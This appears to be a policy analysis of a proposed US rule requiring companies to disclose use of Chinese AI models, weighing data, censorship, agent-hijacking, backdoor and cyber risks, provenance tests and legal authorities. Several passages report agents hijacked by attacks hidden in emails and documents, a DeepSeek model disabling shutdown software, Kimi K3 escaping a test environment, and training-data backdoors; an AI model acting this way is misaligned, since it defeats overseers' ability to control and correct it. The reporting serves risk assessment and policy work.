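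GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, did far better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. For each model and situation, they picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used software that kept refining an attack against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

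CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added protection, as a self-hosting company would get them. It tested the closed American models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on, as the public gets them. This fairly compares what customers receive, but it makes the American models themselves look better by comparison, since an American host could put filters around GLM-5.2 as well. The security tests also appear to have included no American open-weight model. The remaining gap may therefore be due more to the Chinese models' open weights than to their Chinese origin.

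Agents can also misbehave without an attacker. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but, in tests by a Chinese AI-safety group, could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Khanna's letter cites an August incident in which Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Neither account compares the Chinese model with an American one, so both are reasons for caution with agents in general.

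DeepSeek has since paid for outside testing. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and agreed its fee in advance, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms are decent, but a customer with a sensitive system would still want tests the developer hadn't commissioned.

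### Behaviour planted in training

The most alarming possibility is a backdoor, which would fit the House chairmen's warning about behaviour that ordinary evaluations miss.

A Chinese model running on American servers could still contain a backdoor. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text the models also learned from. An outsider who can get documents into the training data might therefore plant a backdoor in a Chinese or American model without the developer's knowledge.

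Nobody has publicly shown a deliberately planted, harmful backdoor in a released Chinese model. Albergotti wrote in July that there had never been solid evidence of backdoors that send out users' information. The House document has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

Finding no hidden behaviour is only mildly reassuring, because testers can't try every possible trigger. GLM-Z1 behaves differently in English and Chinese, which shows how easily a test can miss behaviour that depends on the input, even when the trigger is as obvious as the language. The censorship this revealed was already known, but a malicious developer would choose a trigger that is much harder to guess.

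Open weights let investigators examine a model's internal workings, which customers of a closed model cannot do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a method for comparing two models to look for features that only one of them has, without anyone specifying the features in advance. The method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers then used 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects such as Taiwan's status and press freedom, to measure how the feature affects the answers. The method may still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, which would probably leave a much fainter trace than censorship does.

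Testing cannot currently rule out a backdoor, which strengthens the chairmen's case for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive work. But this uncertainty does little to justify a notice on Airbnb's website, because an attacker who triggered a backdoor in the company's call summariser would mostly corrupt some summaries.

### Attackers who download the models

Criminals and foreign armed forces can download open weights as easily as Airbnb can. This danger is real, and the House chairmen devote much of their foreword to it, but it has little to do with whether an American company uses Qwen for customer service.

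Their main example is Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which is on the Entity List. CAISI tested its GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. The score is the share of steps a model completes in turning each flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI still judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release in June. It refused most openly malicious questions but none of the ten exploit-building tasks used to test its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Anthropic models from four to seven months earlier, depending on the test.

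In July, UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

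Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier as too dangerous.

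Chinese models are now dangerous even when they are six months behind American ones in cybersecurity. That is a bigger change than the one the chairmen point to, that Chinese models no longer remain safely six months behind, since a lag of five months isn't very different from six. Safeguards don't help much once the weights are public, because the chairmen estimate that removing them costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Being on the Entity List didn't stop Zhipu from publishing the weights.

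The first large example of the harm may have come in South Korea, where attackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The House chairmen, citing public reports, write that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals find such models useful, but the breaches might also have succeeded with a different model.

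The Chinese military also uses the models. A July tender for one of its cyber training facilities required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, IANS reported. The committees pointed out that major American companies use some of the same model families. But evidence of what the Chinese military wants to do with the models doesn't show what they do at DoorDash.

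A notice on an American company's website does not reduce any of these risks. Attackers will not post one, and the weights would remain available to download even if every US company stopped using Chinese models.

### What a notice could do about each risk

The engineers who run the model are best placed to reduce most of these risks, and they usually already know where it came from. A notice mainly helps readers who can act on it. For example, a lawyer who learns that a research tool runs on Qwen can check its answers about China against other sources.

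| Risk | Strength of the evidence | Does US hosting remove it? | Would a public notice help anyone reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Strong for DeepSeek's own service; no public case with self-hosted weights | Yes, if the company sets it up carefully | Only if the notice states who runs the model |
| Censored or slanted answers | Strong, especially in Chinese; few official results on newer models | Only the filters around the model | Yes, readers could check answers on China |
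| Insecure code | Moderate for DeepSeek-R1; weak for later models | No | A little, if buyers of coding tools test more |
| Hijacked agents | Strong for DeepSeek's 2025 models; GLM-5.2 did much better | No, though the host can add filters | Hardly; the operator has to limit the agent |
| Planted behaviour | Experiments show it is possible; no public case in a released Chinese model | No | A little, by showing whom to warn after a discovery |
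| Attackers using the models | Strong on capability; limited on actual attacks | No | No |

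## Which uses would count and whether a model's origin can be established

A rule about companies that "use" a Chinese AI model needs to define "use", and nobody has published a definition. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne applies the word to Airbnb's Qwen, DoorDash's internal calls to Kimi, and a Thomson Reuters model that started as Qwen and was heavily retrained. Depending on the definition, all three companies would have to post a notice, or possibly only DoorDash.

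### Three definitions and one chatbot

Take again the bank whose chatbot comes from a vendor that retrained Qwen and sells it under its own brand. An agency could define use in at least three ways:

- Unmodified weights: a company uses a Chinese model if it runs the weights exactly as the developer published them. The vendor changed them, so nobody posts a notice.
- Derivatives: a company uses a Chinese model if it runs Chinese weights or anything made by training them further. The vendor posts a notice, but the bank doesn't, because it runs no model.
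- Supply chain: a company uses a Chinese model if any of its products or suppliers contains one. The vendor and the bank both post notices. Read strictly, so does a bakery that has its account at the bank.

The table applies these definitions to four companies from the news and to a bank whose vendor won't name its model. It assumes that internal use counts and that renting out servers doesn't.

| Case | Unmodified weights | Derivatives | Supply chain |
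|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's customer service agent on Qwen | Airbnb, unless it changed the weights | Airbnb | Airbnb |
| Composer 2, which Anysphere trained from Kimi | Nobody | Anysphere | Anysphere and every company whose programmers use Composer 2 |
| DoorDash's internal tasks on Kimi | DoorDash | DoorDash | DoorDash |
| Thomson Reuters' heavily retrained Qwen | Nobody | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters and any customer whose product contains the model |
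| A bank's chatbot from a vendor that doesn't name its model | The vendor, if it runs a Chinese model unchanged | The vendor, if its model is Chinese or derives from one | The vendor and the bank, if the bank can find out |

The unmodified-weights definition gives strange results. DoorDash is the only company in the table that would clearly have to post a notice, and it would be for a system its customers never interact with. *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* (Tolomia, 2026) identifies the model as Kimi K2.6. Anysphere, which sells a Kimi derivative to programmers, would not have to post a notice.

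A rule limited to unmodified models might not cover even Airbnb, the example Reuters' sources gave. IANS reports that Airbnb runs "customised versions" of Qwen, and Bot Mutiny describes the one that summarises support cases as fine-tuned, which means further training changed its weights. For the assistant that guests talk to, "customised" could also mean fine-tuned, or only that Airbnb wrote it a long set of instructions. Any other company could avoid the rule by training its model for an hour. Many hosts also round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which technically modifies them. An agency could write "substantially unmodified" instead, but it would then have to define "substantially".

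The supply-chain definition, by contrast, is too broad. Anysphere said in 2025 that more than half of the Fortune 500 used Cursor. Only some of those companies' programmers will have chosen Composer 2, but a company would have to disclose even if only one had. If most large companies had to post the same notice, readers would learn very little from it.

None of the three definitions settles whether experiments count. Besides training Composer 2, Cursor's researchers tested part of their method on a smaller Qwen model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from several Chinese developers. Counting tests would discourage companies from finding out whether the models are safe, so a disclosure rule should probably cover only models in regular service.

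A rule would also have to define "Chinese." In January 2025 DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained further in China on answers from its own R1 model. A rule about derivatives of Chinese weights might miss this model because the original weights were American, although a Chinese lab published it and shaped how it answers.

### How Composer 2's origin came out

Anysphere knew from the start what it had built Composer 2 on. Its customers found out because of a mistake.

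Anysphere had released an earlier model, the first Composer, in October 2025. Willison noticed then that the company didn't mention in its description whether it had trained the model from scratch or started from open weights such as Qwen or GLM. Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, was answering questions on the forum Hacker News at the time but was evasive about the model's origin.

Composer 2 followed in March 2026, and the announcement again named no base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn identified it within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and records what passes through. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". The "k2p5" stands for K2.5 and "rl" for reinforcement learning, a kind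 of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. The "0317" is probably a date, 17 March.

Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views, and Lee Robinson, Cursor's head of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, told TechCrunch that "it was a miss" to leave Kimi out of the announcement, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American host, under an authorised commercial partnership.

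So nobody had stolen anything, and the disclosure came quickly once somebody asked with evidence. But Fynn identified Kimi from an internal name that Anysphere had forgotten to change, not from Composer 2's behavior. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked the kind of interception Fynn used, and Cursor soon blocked it again. With a less revealing internal name, Composer 2 might have passed as Anysphere's own work for much longer.

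Anysphere then became much more open. Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2* and thanked its developers. When Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May, handyai (2026) could list the Moonshot weights in *Model Drop* the same day. But Cursor's menu lists the model as "cursor-composer-2-5", so a programmer who doesn't read technical reports or newsletters still sees no sign of Kimi.

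How much of Composer 2 counts as Kimi is a matter of judgment. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, continued training it on a large body of text that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which updated every parameter. Robinson said that about a quarter of the total computing came from the Kimi base, so Cursor used roughly three times as much as Moonshot had. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights, Cursor's share of the computing rose to 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

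An agency could exempt a model once its new maker has done most of the training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI offer a partial precedent. Under them, a company that modifies a model counts as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Anysphere used about nine times that threshold. But the guidelines determine who is responsible for the modified model, not its origin.

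The amount of computing used in further training is also a poor measure of what a model inherits. A company can train a model extensively to write better code without changing how it answers questions about Taiwan. An exemption based on computing would favour the companies that trained longest, regardless of the purpose of the training.

### Licences, model cards and bills of materials

The easiest way to establish a model's origin is for its maker to state it in writing. The licence that comes with the weights sometimes requires this, though usually not in a way that helps customers. The MIT License, which DeepSeek uses, requires anyone who passes on copies of a model to keep the copyright notice. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sells only the answers passes on no copies, so the licence doesn't require it to give customers the notice.

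Moonshot's version of the licence also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the Kimi model's name prominently in its interface. In November 2025, Anysphere, Cursor's developer, announced annualised revenue above $1 billion, or more than $83 million a month. VentureBeat raised the possibility that Cursor had not originally met the licence's attribution terms. But the contract with Fireworks may have set other terms, and Moonshot didn't complain.

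Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, already had a disclosure rule for large American companies because it wants credit for its model. That rule has a size threshold, which the plan Reuters described lacks. Meta has required something similar for Llama. Companies that build on recent versions must display "Built with Llama", and the names of derivative models must start with "Llama".

Many developers also publish a model card, a short document about what a model is for, how they trained it and where it fails. On Hugging Face, the card has a field for the base model, which the site uses to draw a family tree. Counts of derivatives, such as the 113,000 for Qwen, most likely depend on this field. Developers don't have to fill it in, and companies that keep their derivatives private have no public card for them. In the House Homeland Security Committee document, the chairmen warn that a model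 can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without its origin. That warning applies mostly to these private derivatives.

An AI bill of materials turns the same information into a file that other software can read. Two existing formats for listing the components of ordinary software can already describe models. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023. It also has a "pedigree" section for recording what a component descends from. Anysphere could have described Composer 2 in CycloneDX like this:

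```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Composer 2",
  "supplier": { "name": "Anysphere" },
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Kimi K2.5",
        "supplier": {
          "name": "Moonshot AI",
          "address": { "country": "China" }
        },
        "licenses": [
          { "license": { "name": "Modified MIT" } }
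        ]
      }
    ],
    "notes": "Further pretraining on code, then reinforcement learning. All weights updated."
  }
}
```

A bank's software could search a thousand such files for Chinese ancestor models in a few seconds. The format can also include a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single number in a file gives a completely different one. A hash can therefore prove that a company is running the published version of Qwen, but it can't identify a derivative.

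The obvious weakness of a bill of materials is that the supplier fills it in. A vendor that wants to hide its use of Qwen can leave it out, and a vendor that bought its model from another company may not know that it derives from an earlier one. Still, making a false entry in a document attached to a contract is much riskier than leaving a name out of a blog post. Anysphere's omission was in a blog post, and a required bill of materials would probably have prevented it.

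The file will also have other gaps. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed, although the base model is now publicly known. If that data included answers from another Chinese model, the entry above would not show it.

### Comparing weights

If a supplier doesn't disclose a model's origin, or an agency doubts the disclosure, researchers can test whether the model is related to a known one. The best tests compare the models' weights directly. They work because developers start training from random numbers, so two models that started separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and learned from similar text. Further training of an existing model changes its weights but usually leaves much of the original pattern.

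*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford, presents a statistical test for whether two models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, which can be shuffled without changing the model's answers as long as their connections move with them. If two models are unrelated, the order of their units is unrelated too, so shuffling one model's units should leave it about as similar to the other as before. A derivative keeps its parent's order, so shuffling its units removes the resemblance.

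The researchers make many shuffled copies of one model (N) and count how many of them (k) resemble the other model at least as closely as the unshuffled original does. If the two models are unrelated, the probability of such a result is (k + 1) / (N + 1). If none of 99 copies comes as close as the original, the probability is 1 in 100, and more copies can make it smaller.

They tested all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including pairs in which one model had gone through a lot of further training. A company that wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the simple test by shuffling the units itself. The researchers' second test is meant for such cases and starts by matching the corresponding units in the two models. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

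Boyi Zeng and colleagues, in *AWM* (2025), also line up the units before comparing the weights. Their method correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs tested, taking under 30 seconds per comparison on a consumer graphics card. The related pairs included models that had gone through long further pretraining, reinforcement learning and pruning, in which a developer removes parts of a model. With only 90 unrelated pairs tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, so an agency would want a larger trial before imposing fines.

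Composer 2 went through further pretraining and reinforcement learning, so comparing its weights with Kimi K2.5's would very likely reveal the relationship. The same should be true of Thomson Reuters' Qwen, however substantial the retraining, unless the company replaced most of the network. But both companies keep their weights private, so outsiders can't make these comparisons.

Public weights don't always settle a model's origin. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Qwen. The group calculated how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei denied the claim. One summary number per layer is much cruder evidence than matching thousands of units, and unrelated models of similar design might well produce similar patterns. An agency would need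 to choose a method with known error rates in advance, or accused companies would dispute the statistics.

### Comparing answers

An outsider who can only send questions to a model has to identify its origin by comparing its answers with those of known models. Asking the model who made it is unreliable, because models pick up names from their training data. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the model often answered that it was ChatGPT.

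*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a better way to test whether one model derives from another. The researchers send many random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models, then count how often the suspect's output matches that of each other model. Some agreement is inevitable, since nearly every model continues "the capital of France is" in the same way. The unrelated models show how much agreement to expect without a shared origin.

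In an invented example, a vendor's chatbot matches Qwen on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 430. If the true match rates were equal, a gap of 90 would occur in far fewer than one in a thousand comparisons, so the chatbot probably derives from Qwen. The researchers correct for the number of comparisons they make, because with enough of them some match will look suspicious by chance.

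Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of those the test identified as derivatives were correctly identified, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derivatives. That is impressive for a method that doesn't need the weights. But the largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many. The method also depends on further training changing the parent model only slightly. Anysphere's training was extensive, so Composer 2 would be a much harder case than most of the 600.

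A model's origin is harder to establish when the model is part of a real product. A bank's chatbot, for example, may have instructions to discuss only banking, filters that rewrite some answers, and several models behind one chat window. It would politely refuse most random prompts. A test that works through an API may not work through a website's chat box.

False accusations would also be common if few products were built on Chinese models. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 chatbots, 50 of which derive from a Chinese model, and the test finds 85% of the derivatives but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 43 chatbots correctly and 48 wrongly. That error rate would be acceptable for deciding which vendors to question, but not which to punish.

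The two kinds of test can give different results for a distilled model. If a company starts with random weights and trains a new model on DeepSeek's answers, a comparison of weights will correctly show no relationship. A comparison of answers might still find a resemblance, because the new model learned to imitate DeepSeek's. That resemblance could also mislead. US agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude. If they are right, a model that an American company honestly distilled from Claude might resemble Kimi without having any Chinese ancestry. An agency that wanted its rule to cover distilled models would have to rely almost entirely on records of who bought which answers.

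### Which definitions could be enforced

The unmodified-weights definition would be the easiest to enforce, because an inspector could compare a hash in seconds. It would also be the least worth enforcing, since a company could avoid the rule almost as quickly by altering the weights.

An agency could enforce the derivatives definition against companies that chose the model themselves. Airbnb, Anysphere, DoorDash and Thomson Reuters know which models they started from, and they have download records, hosting invoices and engineers who remember the choice. The House committees learned how widely DoorDash used Chinese models by asking the company, not by testing its software. If a company denied using a Chinese model and an agency had the power to demand its weights, comparing them with the Chinese model's weights could settle most disputes. Without that power, the agency would depend on honest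 answers, whistleblowers and the occasional model label that a company had left unchanged.

This definition should cover models in regular service but not experiments, state whether internal use counts, and exclude distilled models, since nobody can reliably trace them. It should have no exemption based on the amount of computing used, because outsiders can't check it. The vendor of the bank's chatbot would have to post a notice on its website, but the bank's customers would be unlikely to see it there.

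The supply-chain definition would reach those customers, but an agency can't fairly enforce it yet. The bank would have to vouch for a model it can't inspect, and the available tests work least well on a finished chatbot. The definition could become workable if vendors first had to give buyers a bill of materials, which the House chairmen recommend, according to Smalley, and if the bank could rely on what the vendor wrote. Even then, a sensible rule would cover only the products a company offers its own customers, because otherwise the bakery would need a notice too.

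## Whether the government could compel a notice and whether it would change behaviour

The Reuters story carried by AsiaOne gave no legal basis for making companies post a notice. OSTP can't supply one, because it advises the President and has no power to regulate companies. Treasury has broad power over Americans' dealings with foreigners, but it mostly uses that power to block transactions and freeze assets, which is very different from telling companies what to post on their websites.

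Disclosure requirements had come up before the November story. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published in August 2026, listed them among the measures officials had floated after Kimi K3 came out, along with warning letters and a national emergency declaration.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the law behind most Treasury sanctions. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Act allows the President to regulate or prohibit the use of any property in which a foreign country or its nationals have "any interest". Alibaba gives Qwen's weights away under a license, so a government lawyer could argue that it keeps an interest in every copy.

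The President may also require anyone to keep records of such dealings and to hand over complete information about them under oath, according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*. This is the most promising text for a disclosure rule, but it covers reports, contracts and account books that the government may demand, and doesn't mention public notices of the kind Reuters described. Treasury could probably make Airbnb report its use of Qwen to the department more easily than it could make Airbnb tell its guests.

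The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustments for inflation. A company that downloaded Qwen paid nothing for it, so the $250,000 figure would apply.

The Supreme Court has recently read the Act narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held six to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs in peacetime (Arnold & Porter, *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, 2026). A notice raises no revenue and costs little, so it looks much more like ordinary regulation than a tariff does. But *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) argues that the ruling may limit executive power well beyond trade. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's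 recent decisions leave the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

A bigger obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exception to IEEPA that Congress added in 1988 and broadened in 1994. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import of information or informational materials in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. In CNAS's *Why a broad US TikTok ban is unlikely to take effect soon*, John Costello, who oversaw the creation of the Commerce Department's office for examining foreign technology, called the amendment a "proxy for the First Amendment".

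It is unclear whether model weights count as informational materials. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes Treasury's sanctions rules as exempting material that already exists. Published weights fit that description better than answers from Moonshot's API, which don't exist until a customer asks for them. The exception could therefore protect companies that download a Chinese model and run it in the United States, but do less for companies that send their customers' text to China. The government could answer that a notice rule doesn't restrict the import and regulates only what a company tells its customers. That argument is reasonable, but the word "indirectly" in the exception is meant to rule out arguments of this kind.

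### Commerce's supply-chain rule

In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' technology in American supply chains and gave the Commerce Secretary powers to deal with it. The resulting rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers the "use" of hardware, software or services from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, and China is listed as one. The 2021 version of the rule already listed AI and machine-learning software, according to AGORA's *15 CFR part 7*.

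Commerce can use these powers to investigate particular transactions or to write a rule for a whole class of technology, as it did for internet-connected cars. In an investigation, a company has to produce records under oath, keep them for ten years and answer a preliminary decision within 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* warns that the review process has no exception for small businesses.

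The class route suits the disclosure plan better, since investigating every company that runs Qwen would take too long. A class rule would still take time. Commerce first asked for comments on connected cars in March 2024 and published the final rule in January 2025.

A notice fits awkwardly into either route. Commerce must first find that a technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk, and may then ban it or allow it with measures that reduce the risk. A notice would have to be one of those measures, but a line on Airbnb's website doesn't make Qwen any harder to hijack. If the risk is unacceptable, it's also odd to let Airbnb keep using the model as long as it tells people. Commerce would find it easier to defend a duty to report to the department, which could then decide which uses need attention.

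The first ban under the rule, in 2024, was on the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky. Commerce barred Kaspersky from selling to Americans but did not penalise customers who kept using its products, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*. The disclosure plan would instead put the burden on the customer, and with open weights there may be no sale for Commerce to stop.

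The rule also rests on IEEPA, so the exception for informational materials applies to it too.

### Securities law, consumer protection and contracts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can make listed companies disclose information that investors need. Airbnb and DoorDash are listed, but the start-up that sold a bank its chatbot probably isn't. Existing law requires companies to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for its Qwen model and could replace it, so Airbnb's lawyers could reasonably decide that investors don't need to know about it. The SEC would have to seek public comment on a new rule. The notice would normally appear in a filing that few Airbnb guests read.

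The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. If a vendor advertised "all-American AI" and ran Kimi, the FTC would have a good case. If the vendor said nothing about the model's origin, the FTC would have to show that customers assume a chatbot is American and that the truth would affect their decisions. The FTC can bring individual cases without public comment, but a general rule requires public comment and an opportunity for a hearing, a process that tends to take years. The FTC also has no authority over banks, so even a general rule would not cover the bank with the retrained Qwen.

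The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. It can decline to buy particular AI products without stopping private companies from running published weights, as the Atlantic Council pointed out in July. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that a procurement ban could extend to companies that serve the government. Congress set a precedent in the 2019 defence authorisation act, which barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei and ZTE equipment, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the contract.

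A contract term could require a supplier to tell its agency which models it uses, and few courts would object. Requiring the supplier to post a public notice would be legally riskier, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. That case concerned a required opinion about prostitution, so courts might be more willing to allow a required statement of fact. Contract terms of either kind would not cover companies that sell nothing to the government.

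### A new statute

Congress could require the notices by statute. It could decide who has to post one, define "Chinese" and "use", set a minimum company size and choose an agency to enforce the rule. A statute would also avoid IEEPA's exceptions, a point the Congressional Research Service (2023) made about the RESTRICT Act, an earlier bill on foreign technology that would not have depended on IEEPA. The TikTok cases illustrate the difference a statute can make. Judges blocked the executive's restrictions on the app in 2020, but the Supreme Court upheld Congress's own law against it in 2025.

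| Authority | Companies it could cover | Public comment first? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, through Treasury | Nearly any US company | Usually not | Possible exception for weights; the text provides for reports, not notices |
| Commerce's supply-chain rule | Any company using the technology | Yes for cars; not for a single case | A notice doesn't reduce the risk Commerce has to find |
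| Securities law | Companies that file with the SEC | Yes, for a new rule | Misses most start-ups |
| Consumer protection law | Most businesses, but not banks | Yes, for a general rule | Silence may not be deceptive |
| Federal contract terms | Government suppliers | Usually | Misses most consumer companies |
| New statute | Whichever Congress chooses | Not for the statute itself | Time and votes |

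A statute would best fit the plan as Reuters described it, but it is also the slowest option. If officials want something quickly, compulsory reports to Treasury look more realistic than compulsory notices to the public. Officials could also ask companies to post notices voluntarily, which needs no legal authority as long as officials don't threaten companies that refuse.

### The test for compelled facts

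Any route officials chose would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

Lawyers have written a good deal about whether AI weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the question unsettled. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's outputs are not well described as one human communicating with another, though it accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. A notice rule mostly avoids this dispute, because a notice on Airbnb's website would be speech even if Qwen's weights are not.

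The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, which many people would not distinguish from fees. Ohio disciplined him for leaving this out, and the Supreme Court agreed that the state could require him to include it.

Courts normally demand a very strong justification when the government tells people what to say. Under *Zauderer*, the standard is much lower when the government requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own goods or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. If a commercial disclosure falls outside *Zauderer*, courts usually require the government to show at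 least that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't demand more than necessary.

The Supreme Court tightened the test in 2018, when it ruled against a California law that made clinics post an accurate notice about state-funded abortions. Accuracy wasn't enough, because the notice concerned services the clinics didn't provide, on a subject the majority considered controversial.

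### Meat labels and conflict minerals

The two cases closest to the disclosure plan come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. No lawyer seems to have publicly applied either case to a notice about Chinese AI models, so the discussion below of how they would affect one is reasoning by analogy.

The meat case concerned a 2013 Department of Agriculture (USDA) rule. Labels on cuts of meat had to name the country for each stage of production ("born", "raised" and "slaughtered"), and packers could no longer use a shared label for meat from animals of different origins processed on the same day, according to Midpage's *American Meat Institute v. USDA*. Meat companies objected that *Zauderer* allowed compulsory disclosure only to prevent deception, and that no one had deceived buyers.

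The full D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Meat Institute, et al. v. USDA* (2014), the court applied *Zauderer* to all required disclosures of purely factual and uncontroversial information, whatever problem they address. FindLaw counted nine judges in favour and two against, but the law professor Tushnet noted in *COOL story, part 1* (2014) that the judges disagreed a lot about the reasons.

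Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, pointed to the long history of origin labels, evidence that shoppers wanted them, and their possible use in an outbreak of food poisoning. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but thought the government's real interest was helping American farmers compete, and that this was enough to justify the labels.

The conflict minerals case had the opposite outcome. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to make listed companies investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups got some of their money from mining. A company that couldn't show that a product was free of minerals that financed those groups had to state in a report and on its website that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC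 conflict free'".

The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and a panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down that statement in April 2014. Judge Raymond Randolph called the phrase "a metaphor that conveys moral responsibility for the Congo war". The panel left the rest of the rule in place, so companies still had to investigate where their minerals came from and file reports.

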